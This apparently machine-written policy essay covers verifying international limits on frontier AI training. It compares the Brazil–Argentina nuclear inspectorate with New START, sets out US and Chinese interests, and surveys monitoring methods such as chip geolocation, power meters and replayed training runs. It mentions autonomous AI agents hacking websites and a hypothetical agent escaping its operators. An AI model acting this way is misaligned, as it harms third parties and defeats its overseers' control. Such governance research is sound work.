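Brazil and Argentina had less and less to fear from each other. Civilian government returned to Argentina in 1983 and to Brazil in 1985, which helped, but their military governments had already settled the dam dispute and signed the first nuclear agreement. Neither country had a bomb to give up or an enemy that made one seem necessary. Later presidents sometimes disliked each other intensely, as Lula da Silva and Javier Milei did, but the inspections continued. The United States and Russia kept thousands of warheads to deter each other, and by 2022 the United States was arming Ukraine against a Russian invasion. This difference in interests explains more of the outcome than any other.

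A joint staff would probably not have saved New START. Joint inspectors would still have needed Russia's permission to enter a missile base, and the International Atomic Energy Agency lost access in Iran despite its large permanent staff. ABACC's staff may have mattered more in ordinary years, since they gave each country people who knew the other's plants and whose careers were tied to the arrangement.

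How long each treaty was set to last may have mattered too. ABACC's treaty has no expiry date, so a government that wanted to leave would have to withdraw openly. New START allowed one extension, which the two sides used in 2021. After that, the United States could let it lapse by leaving Putin's offer unanswered.

Equal size does little to explain why some inspection arrangements last. Brazil has more than four times as many people as Argentina, yet their agency lasted, while New START ended even though the American and Russian nuclear arsenals were almost equal. Brazil and Argentina had similar levels of nuclear skill, so each could judge what the other showed it. They also had no third rival in the region. The United States, by contrast, came to see a limit shared only with Russia as a handicap against China. A training limit agreed by two AI powers could lose support in the same way if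 a third caught up.

Outside pressure influenced Brazil and Argentina, but no outside power could put similar pressure on the United States and Russia. Supplier countries restricted nuclear exports to Brazil and Argentina, which gave both a reason to reassure foreigners. Yet both had built secret enrichment plants while under such pressure, so pressure alone cannot have been enough to make them accept inspections. ABACC also proved useful to them later, when the main nuclear exporters agreed in 2011 to treat its inspections, for the time being, as an alternative to the Additional Protocol, which neither country had accepted.

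Two pairs are too few to show how much each of these causes contributed, because the pair that lasted had all of a joint staff, a permanent treaty, outside pressure and little to fear. ABACC may also be more a result of good relations than a cause of them, and Brazil and Argentina might have stayed at peace without it. India and Pakistan, a third pair, have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every January since 1992, through several military crises, but neither lets the other's inspectors in. No two nuclear-armed rivals have set up a joint inspectorate, so nobody knows whether one could survive a crisis like the war in Ukraine.

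## What the leading AI states and the rest want from an AI body

Brazil and Argentina kept inspecting each other's nuclear facilities because neither wanted a bomb enough to break the arrangement. The United States and China, by contrast, both want the most capable AI, and would accept limits on it only if they feared something more than falling behind, such as an accident or the other's next model. Most other states want access to AI first, and protection from what the two leaders do with it second.

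### The United States: ahead and reluctant to slow down

On 20 November 2026, Donald Trump told reporters that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi Jinping would set "joint guardrails" for it. He did not say what the guardrails would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In September he had resisted any slowdown and called safety concerns a "hoax" (TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026)). At his summit with Xi that month, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead (ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

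At home, the Trump administration relies on voluntary cooperation. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin 2026), a paper for the American think tank the Hoover Institution, describes an executive order of June 2026 under which developers may share their models with federal evaluators. Nothing in the order may be read as authorising compulsory licensing. Trump had withdrawn a more ambitious draft because he did not want to hinder American leadership. An AI verification body would have to demand more from American companies than their own government does.

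The administration's main stated fear is losing to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI talks, called American developers' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If the administration sees that lead as a defence, it will be slow to trade it for inspections. Verified limits could in principle preserve the lead, since China would have to stop too. But Bessent thinks China is probably "many years behind" in chips, and the administration has little reason to freeze its lead if it expects that lead to grow.

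Kyle Chan, the Brookings fellow who doubts that an AI arms control treaty is near, told The Straits Times that Trump's belief in the American lead gives him more leeway to approve discussions with China. If he is right, the belief that makes the United States more willing to talk also means it needs less from an agreement. It could need more if China caught up, but it might then fear that any pause would let China overtake it.

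The Trump administration is divided over selling American AI chips to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured the sales, while Bessent is more hawkish. Trump now says he wants China to get only older chips, but he has also pointed out that China will make its own if it cannot buy them. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has favoured the sales too, but his company has a commercial interest in them, so his view is poor evidence of what the government would accept in a treaty. The dispute matters to verification because an inspectorate could check Nvidia's sales against the company's records, but would need access to Chinese factories to count chips made in China.

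Trump also said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he enforces this, more of the world's AI chips will be in the United States, and an inspectorate would depend even more on American permission.

### China: behind on chips and wary of exclusion

Chinese officials are more specific about exclusion than about AI risk, which they discuss in general terms. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should keep AI "under human control", according to Rediff, and the Chinese embassy in Washington used almost the same words in The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*. A week earlier, Foreign Minister Wang Yi asked Americans visiting Beijing for more cooperation on AI and objected to treating technology too much as a security issue (VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026)).

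On 16 November, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about an agreement on AI supply chains that the United States had signed with nine countries. The ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied that AI belongs to all humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive groups around it, according to China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026).

China has good reason to worry about being shut out. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from data centres rented abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips. Two days before the November summit in Shenzhen began, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on chip exports and rented computing. China's commerce ministry called this a breach of the two leaders' agreement and threatened countermeasures. But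 on 24 November it extended a pause on its export curbs on gallium and other minerals, as The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports.

A verified limit on training would restrain the American developers that China is trying to catch and give Chinese chipmakers time to improve, but it could also keep China in second place. Tighter American export controls on chips make an agreement more valuable to China by worsening its prospects without one. They also make it harder for Chinese leaders to believe that the United States wants an agreement for the sake of safety.

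Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, judges that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or to its training processes. It thinks China's refusal and American reluctance to constrain industry make enforceable agreements politically untenable for now. This is Chatham House's own reading of Chinese interests, and Beijing might bargain. Even if the reading is right, China could still let inspectors count chips and measure power without showing them any code, much as Brazil hid its centrifuges from inspectors at Resende.

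A chip count would raise a different difficulty, because China would have a reason to leave out chips that its buyers had obtained illegally under American law, even if it meant to keep the training limit. If the forecast is right, those chips would provide 7% of China's advanced compute. Declaring them would show Washington how much had got past its controls, and investigators might use the identifying numbers to trace the sellers. An amnesty for chips acquired before the treaty might solve this, but Washington would have to forgive the buyers it is now trying to stop.

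### States with part of the industry

In a September statement, twenty governments and the European Commission asked UN members to explore an international institution. This is the clearest request for verification from outside the two leading powers. Most of these governments would have far fewer frontier developers to open to inspection than the United States or China, so they give up relatively little by supporting inspectors.

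At home, many governments with some AI industry have become less willing to regulate AI. Chatham House reports that the European Union has shifted from safety towards "competitiveness", under pressure from companies and out of fear of an American backlash. France and Germany lobbied to weaken the EU's rules for the large models that other AI products are built on. Britain's government promised to regulate AI but concentrated on attracting American investment.

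States that do not lead in AI fear falling behind and being harmed by systems they do not control. The American developer OpenAI has acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked into several websites, including an Australian government data portal. Verified limits on foreign developers would reduce such risks, but Australia could hardly have imposed them alone.

Without limits, such states can do fairly well as long as the United States keeps supplying them. It offers them a place in "Pax Silica", which Chatham House describes as a grouping based on shared interests in supply chains and economic advantage rather than on democratic values. Members can expect chips and investment, so they have less reason to press the United States over inspections. But the arrangement is insecure, because American rules on overseas data centres can change in a week, as they did in November. A few members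 have leverage. The Netherlands, for example, could withhold the machines that print advanced chips, though it would lose sales and anger its most powerful ally.

### States with neither AI developers nor chips

According to Chatham House, most developing countries' top priority is access to computing, data and infrastructure, and they depend on the United States or China for the technology. China has built its diplomacy around this priority. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026)). China's foreign ministry says the idea reflects the aspirations of the Global South and is meant to narrow the gap between countries with AI and those without.

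The offer probably matches what many poorer countries want, although Beijing is speaking on their behalf and a government may sign such an agreement for many reasons, including to please China. The offer resembles the help with reactors and cancer treatment that made the International Atomic Energy Agency attractive to states with nothing to inspect.

A poor country would gain protection from AI accidents abroad and give up little, unless the limits on AI development kept it from ever building advanced systems or fewer new models meant less help for its hospitals and farms. How well it does without an agreement depends on rivalry between the suppliers. While Washington and Beijing compete for partners, it can ask each for better terms. It would lose that leverage if the two jointly ran a body that controlled access to chips. Some poor countries may therefore prefer the present competition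 to a well-run inspectorate, even if they are worried about AI.

### What exists, and what it can check

Governments have created several AI forums since 2024. None of them can enter a data centre without the owner's consent.

| Forum | Who takes part | What it does | Power to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | Reviews existing research and reports each year | None |
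| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members | Governments and others discuss policy | None |
| Network of state AI institutes | Ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU, but not China | Compares methods and runs joint tests of models | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 signatories of its founding agreement | Intended to promote cooperation and access | None announced |
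| US-China AI dialogue and incident channel | The two governments | Exchanges views, and is meant to carry warnings | None |

The two UN forums include the states with no AI industry, which other forums mostly leave out. But the United States was one of two countries to vote against appointing the scientific panel's members in February 2026. The panel covers only non-military uses of AI and relies on existing research, so it could not examine a secret training run. Chatham House adds that UN bodies lack the speed and technical skill to keep up with AI, and that spending cuts are making this worse. It also fears that negotiating by consensus will weaken whatever members agree.

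The network of institutes has more technical skill. Its members test real models, and their exercises help them compare how different countries measure the same risk. However, they rely on developers for access, and the network does not include China, one of the two countries that any agreement on training would have to cover.

The World AI Cooperation Organization will have its headquarters in Shanghai. The aim stated in its agreement, to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and equitable direction", does not require inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) spent its first decade mainly on technical help, so an organisation that begins this way can add inspectors later. But both superpowers were members of the IAEA from the start, and it became an inspectorate because both wanted one. An organisation founded and hosted by China would have to convince the United States that its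 inspectors were not working for the Chinese government.

The US-China dialogue involves the two states that matter most to a training limit. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to begin new talks on AI safety, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). Bessent then proposed a way for each side to notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security. China did not publicly endorse the idea at first, the Afghan news agency Khaama Press reported from the preparatory talks in New York. By 26 September both governments had announced that they would set up a dialogue and a channel for incidents, and hold the next exchange in November (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)).

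The United States and China do not yet agree on a name for their AI dialogue. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), while Chinese statements refer to artificial intelligence. More importantly, neither government has defined an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asks whether the term would cover a stolen model or a market crash. The two governments also have not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

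The dialogue is also part of the trade talks. China's commerce ministry said in September that the first round had taken place under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the round. The link to trade gives the AI talks senior attention and a regular timetable, but a quarrel over tariffs or minerals could interrupt them. The nuclear agency and the chemical weapons inspectorate have their own treaties, so their work does not stop when a trade truce ends.

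The two sides set the next round for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. It is unclear whether they met that day. Trump and Xi themselves discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and they will have another chance in December, when Trump hosts G20 leaders in Florida.

### Why restraint may not last

Koonin, a physicist and former US energy official, argues that states will not restrain AI development for long even if they sign an agreement to do so. He thinks countries keep international commitments while these demand little and break them when the burden becomes visible. He mainly compares such an agreement to climate agreements, whose targets governments have repeatedly missed. The costs of cutting emissions are immediate and fall on particular industries, while the benefits are distant and shared with countries that do nothing.

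Koonin expects AI to be harder still, because it offers military power as well as economic gain. A country with better AI may have an advantage in intelligence, cyber operations and planning, so one that stops while a rival continues accepts both a strategic and an economic loss. Countries would be more tempted to break an agreement as AI became more decisive in war. Koonin also thinks the burden would be unequal, because outsiders could check whether an open society was complying but not whether an authoritarian one was.

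Koonin also argues that voters would oppose limits on AI. Most countries gave up nuclear weapons without their citizens missing much, but giving up better AI could mean worse cancer diagnosis, slower drug development and lower harvests. Doctors, farmers and teachers would join software companies in opposing the limits, and he doubts that any government could hold out against them indefinitely.

This argument is serious and American policy mostly fits it, but some of its steps are weaker than others. Koonin says that a credit card and a cloud account are enough to build dangerous AI, and that training a model with 70 billion parameters on rented chips looks from outside like running a weather forecast. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each fragment of text. Meta trained a model of that size on 15 trillion fragments in 2024, which works out to about 6 × 10²⁴ operations,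 six times the ceiling in the draft treaty discussed in the first section. At the chip speed assumed there, the run would take 3.5 million chip-hours, or about 4,900 chips for a month. An outsider might well mistake it for a weather forecast, but the company renting out the chips would have records of it, including the customer, an invoice and a log.

His claim about unequal compliance also assumes that inspectors could never enter a closed society. The Soviet Union was more closed than China is today, yet it let American inspectors live beside a missile plant. The climate comparison is imperfect too, because an AI accident could harm the country that caused it within hours.

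A limit on the largest training runs would preserve some of the benefits Koonin lists. Existing systems, including those that read scans and predict the weather, would stay in use, and smaller ones could still improve. The loss would be whatever larger models might have added. Not all voters want faster development either. In the American midterm elections of November 2026, voters from both parties opposed unrestricted growth in data centres, according to KJZZ. Koonin anticipated some of this resistance, and argues that it is about energy and the uses of AI rather than whether the United States should lead. He is probably right about the motive, but a government that cannot get permission for new data centres will give up less by accepting a limit on their use.

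A simple comparison shows what his argument depends on. Let C be the share of yearly output a country gives up by accepting limits, D the share it would lose in a disaster, and q the amount by which the limits reduce the yearly chance of that disaster. Leaving military advantage aside, the limits are worth having if

q × D > C.

Chatham House cites a conservative estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by about 0.5% over ten years. If limits gave up all of that gain, and a disaster would cost a full year's output, then by the tenth year the limits would have to cut the yearly risk of disaster by more than half a percentage point to be worthwhile. If AI would have added 5%, they would have to cut it by more than five points. Koonin expects C to grow as AI improves, making restraint harder. But more capable AI may also be more dangerous, which would raise q.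 His conclusion follows only if the benefits grow faster than the danger, and nobody yet knows whether they will.

Leaders who think the danger is a hoax put q near zero, so to them no limit is worth what they would give up. A change in what governments believe about AI risk could therefore matter more to an agreement than a better method of inspection.

### Where interests overlap

Neither the United States nor China gains from an AI agent that escapes its operators, because such an agent serves no government and may attack computers in any country. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asks what would happen if one broke into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. The attack would appear to the victim to come from its main rival, and it is unclear how that rival could show that it had not ordered it.

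A much simpler error nearly caused something similar in spring 2026, according to unnamed sources cited by TechSpot. An American intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying materials for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air, when officials discovered that the claim came from a chatbot's mistake. If the account is accurate, neither side wanted the confrontation, and it would have harmed both.

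Both governments also want to keep weapons from spreading to others. A model that helps a small group design a virus threatens both countries, much as the spread of nuclear weapons threatened both superpowers. The historian Niall Ferguson goes further in another Hoover paper, which Koonin summarises, arguing that the AI race is dangerous enough to justify a rapid move to a US-China détente built on AI arms control.

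Even Koonin accepts that some narrow agreements could work. He suggests bans on lethal weapons that act without meaningful human control, on using AI to design biological or chemical weapons, and on AI-enabled attacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons. In each case the possible harm is severe and states would give up little of value by accepting a ban. His model is DNA screening, in which companies that make genetic material check each order against a list of dangerous sequences. Screening works because few customers have a good reason to order those sequences and the orders pass through companies that can refuse them.

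Cyberattack is a more doubtful case. Both countries want to prevent attacks by criminals and runaway agents. But Bessent also alleges that Chinese models have been involved in cyberattacks, and both countries have cyber forces they would want to keep. They could agree to warn each other about accidents without giving up deliberate attacks, but each would then have to decide whether a given intrusion was an accident.

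The Shenzhen understanding that people must take part in military decisions has a similar weakness. Bessent announced it, but China, in its account, said only that AI should stay under human control and did not mention limits on weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Washington has not said how much human involvement is enough either. If an officer approves an operation once and AI then picks 500 targets, one government could say a person had been in charge and the other could deny it.

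### From warnings to limits

An incident channel costs its members very little. Suppose it cost the United States $300 million a year, about 0.001% of national output. By the earlier comparison, it would be worth having if it cut the yearly chance of a disaster by one in 100,000. Even a government that thought AI risk was greatly exaggerated might accept that. Each member also decides what to report and when, so no foreign inspectors have to enter its facilities. Agreement on a channel is therefore only weak evidence that the same governments would accept a limit that could make them fall behind in AI.

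Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said in September that export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the AI talks with China, according to Khaama Press. A limit on AI training would mostly restrict how a country uses its chips, so China would be unlikely to discuss one without raising the chips it is not allowed to buy. Under the present arrangement, the two sides can exchange warnings for years without discussing export controls.

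A channel could still lead to verification, because warnings alone may not be believed. Suppose an intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. A government responsible for an accident will always say so, but one that ordered an attack will also call it an accident four times in five. Hearing the claim then raises the chance that it was an accident from 50% to only about 56%. If the government also hands over computer logs that an attacker could convincingly fake only one time in ten, the chance rises to about 93%. Two states that used the channel seriously would soon want evidence of this kind, and would need experts whom both trusted to judge it.

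Bessent also expects the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. If they came to use the same tests, they would have a common way to judge which models are dangerous, which any limit based on what models can do would require. But they can compare methods without revealing their results. Former American officials quoted by Chow see the talks as a way to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities, which gives China a reason to reveal as little as possible.

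Earlier rivals moved from warnings to inspections slowly or not at all. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, agreed on their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, and began inspecting each other's missile sites only in 1988. India and Pakistan still exchange lists of nuclear sites but do not inspect them. States may not have twenty-five years to make the same progress on AI, because a limit on training that makes sense today could be useless within a few years.

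Chatham House thinks a substantive system may emerge only after a crisis, once states stand to lose more by doing nothing than by cooperating. Trump's change of tone gives this some support. He announced the joint guardrails after a series of technology outages in the United States, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. But a crisis can also divide rivals. If an AI system damaged American infrastructure and investigators traced it to China, Congress would be more likely to demand retaliation than a shared inspectorate.

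Some of the present goodwill may also be temporary. According to The Straits Times, Xi wants calm relations with Washington before a Communist Party congress in 2027 at which he is likely to win a fourth term. Trump's position on guardrails changed within two months. Governments can set up a hotline during a short period of goodwill, but a body with inspectors would take much longer to negotiate and would then have to survive leaders who might not want it.

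## Whether states without frontier AI could check those that have it

Most members of an AI verification body would have no AI industry, but they would still have to decide whether to believe reports that a great power had kept or broken the rules.

### Where the chips, developers and testers are

The United States received about 72% of the AI computing power that chipmakers supplied between 2022 and June 2026, China received less than 10%, and all other countries together received about 18%. These are estimates by the research group Epoch AI, reported in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*. The American share is still growing and reached 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the chips by number, but its chips were on average only about half as powerful as those worldwide. Other measures put China's share a little higher. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*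 puts it at around 11% by electrical power, and Epoch AI estimated that China had 15% of the performance of large chip clusters in May 2025.

The number of data centres in a country is a poor measure of its computing power. The United States has 5,427 AI data centres, Germany 529, Britain 523 and China 449, according to La Nación's *Estados Unidos concentra la mayor cantidad de centros de datos*. Yet Epoch AI describes Germany's role among large AI clusters as marginal. An inspectorate that assigned staff by the number of sites would send more inspectors to Germany than to China.

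Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Some of their data centres are abroad, so a government can have thousands of advanced chips on its territory and know little about what they are used for. Inspectors could not solve this by watching only the leading developers, because other organisations probably use most of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI.

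The United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing behind frontier models, according to *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*. American developers released 50 notable models in 2025, Chinese developers 30 and South Korean developers 5, La Nación reports, citing Stanford University's AI Index. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, cite the same index for the American figure of 59 given in the first section, but the United States leads on either count.

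Some states without frontier developers have their own evidence. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and South Korean firms supply the fast memory those chips need. These companies' production records would help show how many chips exist, regardless of what the United States and China declared. But China objects to Taiwan's membership of most international organisations, so an AI body might have to get TSMC's records from the company itself or from its customers.

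### What Britain can test and what it must ask for

Britain's AI Security Institute can test other countries' models before release only if the developers agree, which they have no legal duty to do (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). The institute has about six times the budget of its American counterpart, and in 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American developer Anthropic. Britain can supply the staff, the test questions and a judgement of the results, but if a developer declined, the institute would have nothing to test until the model came out.

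These tests show what a finished model can do, but not how many operations its training took or whether the developer has a stronger model it has not submitted. Scher and Thiergart add that the tester must be sure it has been given the right model. Secure areas inside some chips could help, because they can run only code that both sides have approved, without revealing either side's sensitive data to the other. But Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could withstand attack by a well-resourced state.

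The American and Chinese governments depend on developers too. Lee and Hedlin point out that the White House's accord with leading AI companies appears to leave most safety testing to the companies. They also question whether any federal body would have enough computing power to run its own tests. China has no specialised national institute, and several ministries and agencies share oversight. Its government has sent officials to Chinese laboratories to discuss possible limits on releasing the most advanced models, according to Delo, but it still needs its own testing teams.

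### Records and visits

To check a limit, inspectors need a precise claim, such as "this data centre ran no training job above 10²⁴ operations in March". *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how governments could turn broad goals into claims like this. The Safe AI Forum, which organises dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists, published the paper five days after the Shenzhen summit. The paper discusses three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. For a training limit, a visit by inspectors would be oversight, repeating a reported calculation would be proof, and a monitoring device in the data centre would be infrastructure. Shih and colleagues say the methods vary in maturity and need more testing that involves governments and companies.

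Some governments already ask developers to declare their training runs but cannot independently check the figures. The European Union places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and Ansari found that it relies on what those developers report. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a United Nations briefing paper, warns that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight.

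A declaration is easier to check when somebody else holds a matching record. Cloud companies' billing records show which chips each customer used and for how long, and Ansari rates these records as usable now. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) think it would take about a year to set up checks on where exported chips are, who uses them and what for. The US export control office, the exporters or accredited private auditors could carry out these checks.

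Such records expose a company's customers and capacity but not its code. But American companies hold most of them, so other members would have to trust those companies. Auditors from a third country might make this easier to accept.

Scher and Thiergart judge that inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately, because counting chips and installing cameras requires no new technology. These visits would reveal the layout and security of the host's site. But without special tools, even an inspector in the same room as a computer "can learn essentially nothing" about its computations, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Members without their own inspector present would have to trust the report of the inspectors who were there.

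Chips could also report their own location, which would let a small state do some of the checking from home. A server sends the chip a question, the chip signs its answer with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Since no signal travels faster than light, an answer that takes t seconds means the chip is no farther away than

d = c × t / 2,

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 km a second. If the answer takes four thousandths of a second, the chip is within 600 km. From a server in Singapore, that would rule out China but not Malaysia or Indonesia. The host would reveal only roughly where its chips were. Any member could run a server, but it would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the chip. Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better security before states can rely on this method.

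### Evidence from the machines

A large training run draws a lot of electricity for weeks, and a power meter can record this without revealing the developer's methods. But Ansari found no published study of how often inspectors would mistake other heavy computing for AI training. Software that combines power readings with other measurements has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but only where operators cooperated. Even at that accuracy, most of the jobs it flagged would be something else if training were rare. If 10 of a centre's 1,000 jobs are AI training and the software classifies 95% of each kind correctly, it will flag nine or ten training jobs and about fifty others.

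*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance alone. Three use hardware: security features inside chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The paper draws on 18 expert interviews but had not yet gone through formal peer review.

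Features built into a chip could reveal the most about what it computes, but every state would have to trust the companies that designed and made it. American companies design most advanced chips and a Taiwanese company makes them, so China has an obvious reason to fear a back door. One proposed design for counting a chip's operations would use less than 1% of the circuits on an H100. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and another four years to get them into enough chips.

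Rivals could jointly examine a device that sits outside the chip before installing it, and Baker and colleagues say some versions would work with existing chips. But data passing between chips can include parts of the model, so the host would have to trust the device not to leak that data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record digital fingerprints of the data entering and leaving a group of chips, without a processor that both sides must trust. A digital fingerprint is a short number computed from a large file. It changes if anyone alters the file but does not reveal the file's contents.

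Scher and Thiergart also see promise in a simpler method, which limits how much data can pass between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently join other groups in a large training run. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code, so even a state with few experts could follow the check. But at the chip speed assumed in the first section, a single group could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about six months. The method is therefore better suited to a higher ceiling on training runs, or to smaller groups.

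### Running the work again

To let others confirm a training job, a developer can save a copy of the model at regular intervals, along with the code and data for each stage. The verifier picks some stages at random, repeats each one from the saved copy at its start and checks that the result matches the next saved copy. If 50 of the 1,000 stages in a log were false, repeating 60 would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them and would take 6% of the original computing. For a permitted run of just under 10²⁴ operations, 46 H100s could do this in a month, and a few middle-sized states could jointly afford that many.

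Finding a place to run the checks would be harder. The developer must trust that its code and model won't leak from the data centre, and the verifier must trust that nobody has rigged the computers. Scher and Thiergart call such mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order". A state that neither great power suspects might be able to host the data centre.

Cryptography could reduce what the developer has to show. According to the American security publication Lawfare, one side can run an agreed program on its private data and prove that the right program ran on the right data, while the other side sees only the result. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says chips such as the H100 can already do this on a limited scale for less sensitive work, but highly sensitive work would require serious investment in secure data centres. The idea also has support in China, where *Safety of AI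 needs proof, not promises*, a commentary by Dong on Tsinghua University's website, calls for tests that outsiders can repeat and proofs that reveal nothing about a model's weights or data.

### What could work now

Researchers disagree about how soon states could verify a training limit. Scher and Thiergart think states could probably verify many AI agreements even if they had to do it very soon. Harack and colleagues rate rules on data centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. They differ mainly in how much openness they assume. Scher and Thiergart expect physical access to make up for missing technology, while Harack and colleagues assume that states will protect their most sensitive uses of AI. A government that wanted a treaty next year would therefore have to show foreigners much more than one that could wait for better instruments.

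Waiting could also make verification harder. Ansari assessed 20 hardware methods and found that those most needed for treaties are the least developed. By the time they are ready, chip production may have spread beyond the few factories that make it fairly easy to monitor now. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that in July 2026, leading figures at the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development.

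Whistleblower programmes and interviews are closer to ready because they need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work. Baker and colleagues recommend combining layers so that one can catch what another misses. If each of the six layers had, say, an independent 30% chance of exposing a violation, all six together would have an 88% chance, and the three that rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence services) would have a 66% chance. A member with no foreign intelligence service could directly use only whistleblowers and interviews, which would give it a 51% chance.

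Better evidence may not settle how much checking is enough. In 1963, the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, and the Soviet Union offered three. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* argues that both numbers came from political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, not from seismologists. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. The article predicts a similar problem with AI, because protecting secrets leaves doubts that domestic opponents of a treaty can use to demand more inspection.

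Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that legal, commercial and sovereignty objections may become a problem for inspectors before technical limits do. They also acknowledge that their analysis does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

### Whether weaker members could judge for themselves

If the body reported that it could not account for 600,000 chip-hours in a great power's data centre, a member with no AI industry would need several things to check that finding: the measurements, a method for interpreting them, experts who understand the method, and computers to run the analysis. The body could not simply share its data with every member, as the nuclear test-ban network does, because a data centre's logs could reveal a developer's methods.

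Pooling staff would help most. Ten states that each paid $3 million a year could fund a joint team with twice the budget of the American testing centre. Harack and colleagues think agreements to pool resources can already be verified, so states could start pooling before they solved the harder problems. The team's experts could help repeat a training job and tell their governments what they had seen, without taking the logs home.

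Those experts would need to be competent and independent of one another. If three experts each judge a case correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. If all three trained at the same company and share the same blind spots, the majority may do no better than one of them alone. Small states would struggle to avoid this, because few places outside the leading developers offer experience with the largest models.

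Shared equipment would help less. Members could publish the design of a monitoring device and let each state pick a few of the devices at random to take apart. But Baker and colleagues say that checking a chip's physical layout against its published design is an open research problem, and many states have no chip engineers who could attempt it.

If the body's methods were open, any university could test its software on invented data and look for mistakes. If the body also published a digital fingerprint of each log as it collected it, any member could later use an ordinary computer to confirm that nobody had altered a log it was shown. This check would not show whether the log was true when the body collected it.

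Whether weaker states could check stronger ones also depends on the type of rule. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements, which trained experts can check against objective standards. No comparable measurement shows in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. A limit on computing operations is closer to the nuclear case, and weaker members with a pooled team of experts could judge much of the evidence themselves. If the rule instead banned "dangerous" models, they would mostly have to choose which expert to believe. Under either rule, they would depend on states with satellites and spies to find hidden sites.

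### How a fixed limit ages

A limit on computing operations is easier to check than a limit on danger, but it becomes less useful as developers learn to do more with less computing. According to Stanford HAI, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The difference in training computing may be smaller, because developers can train a small model on more text. Matching results on a few benchmarks also do not show that the two models are equally capable overall.

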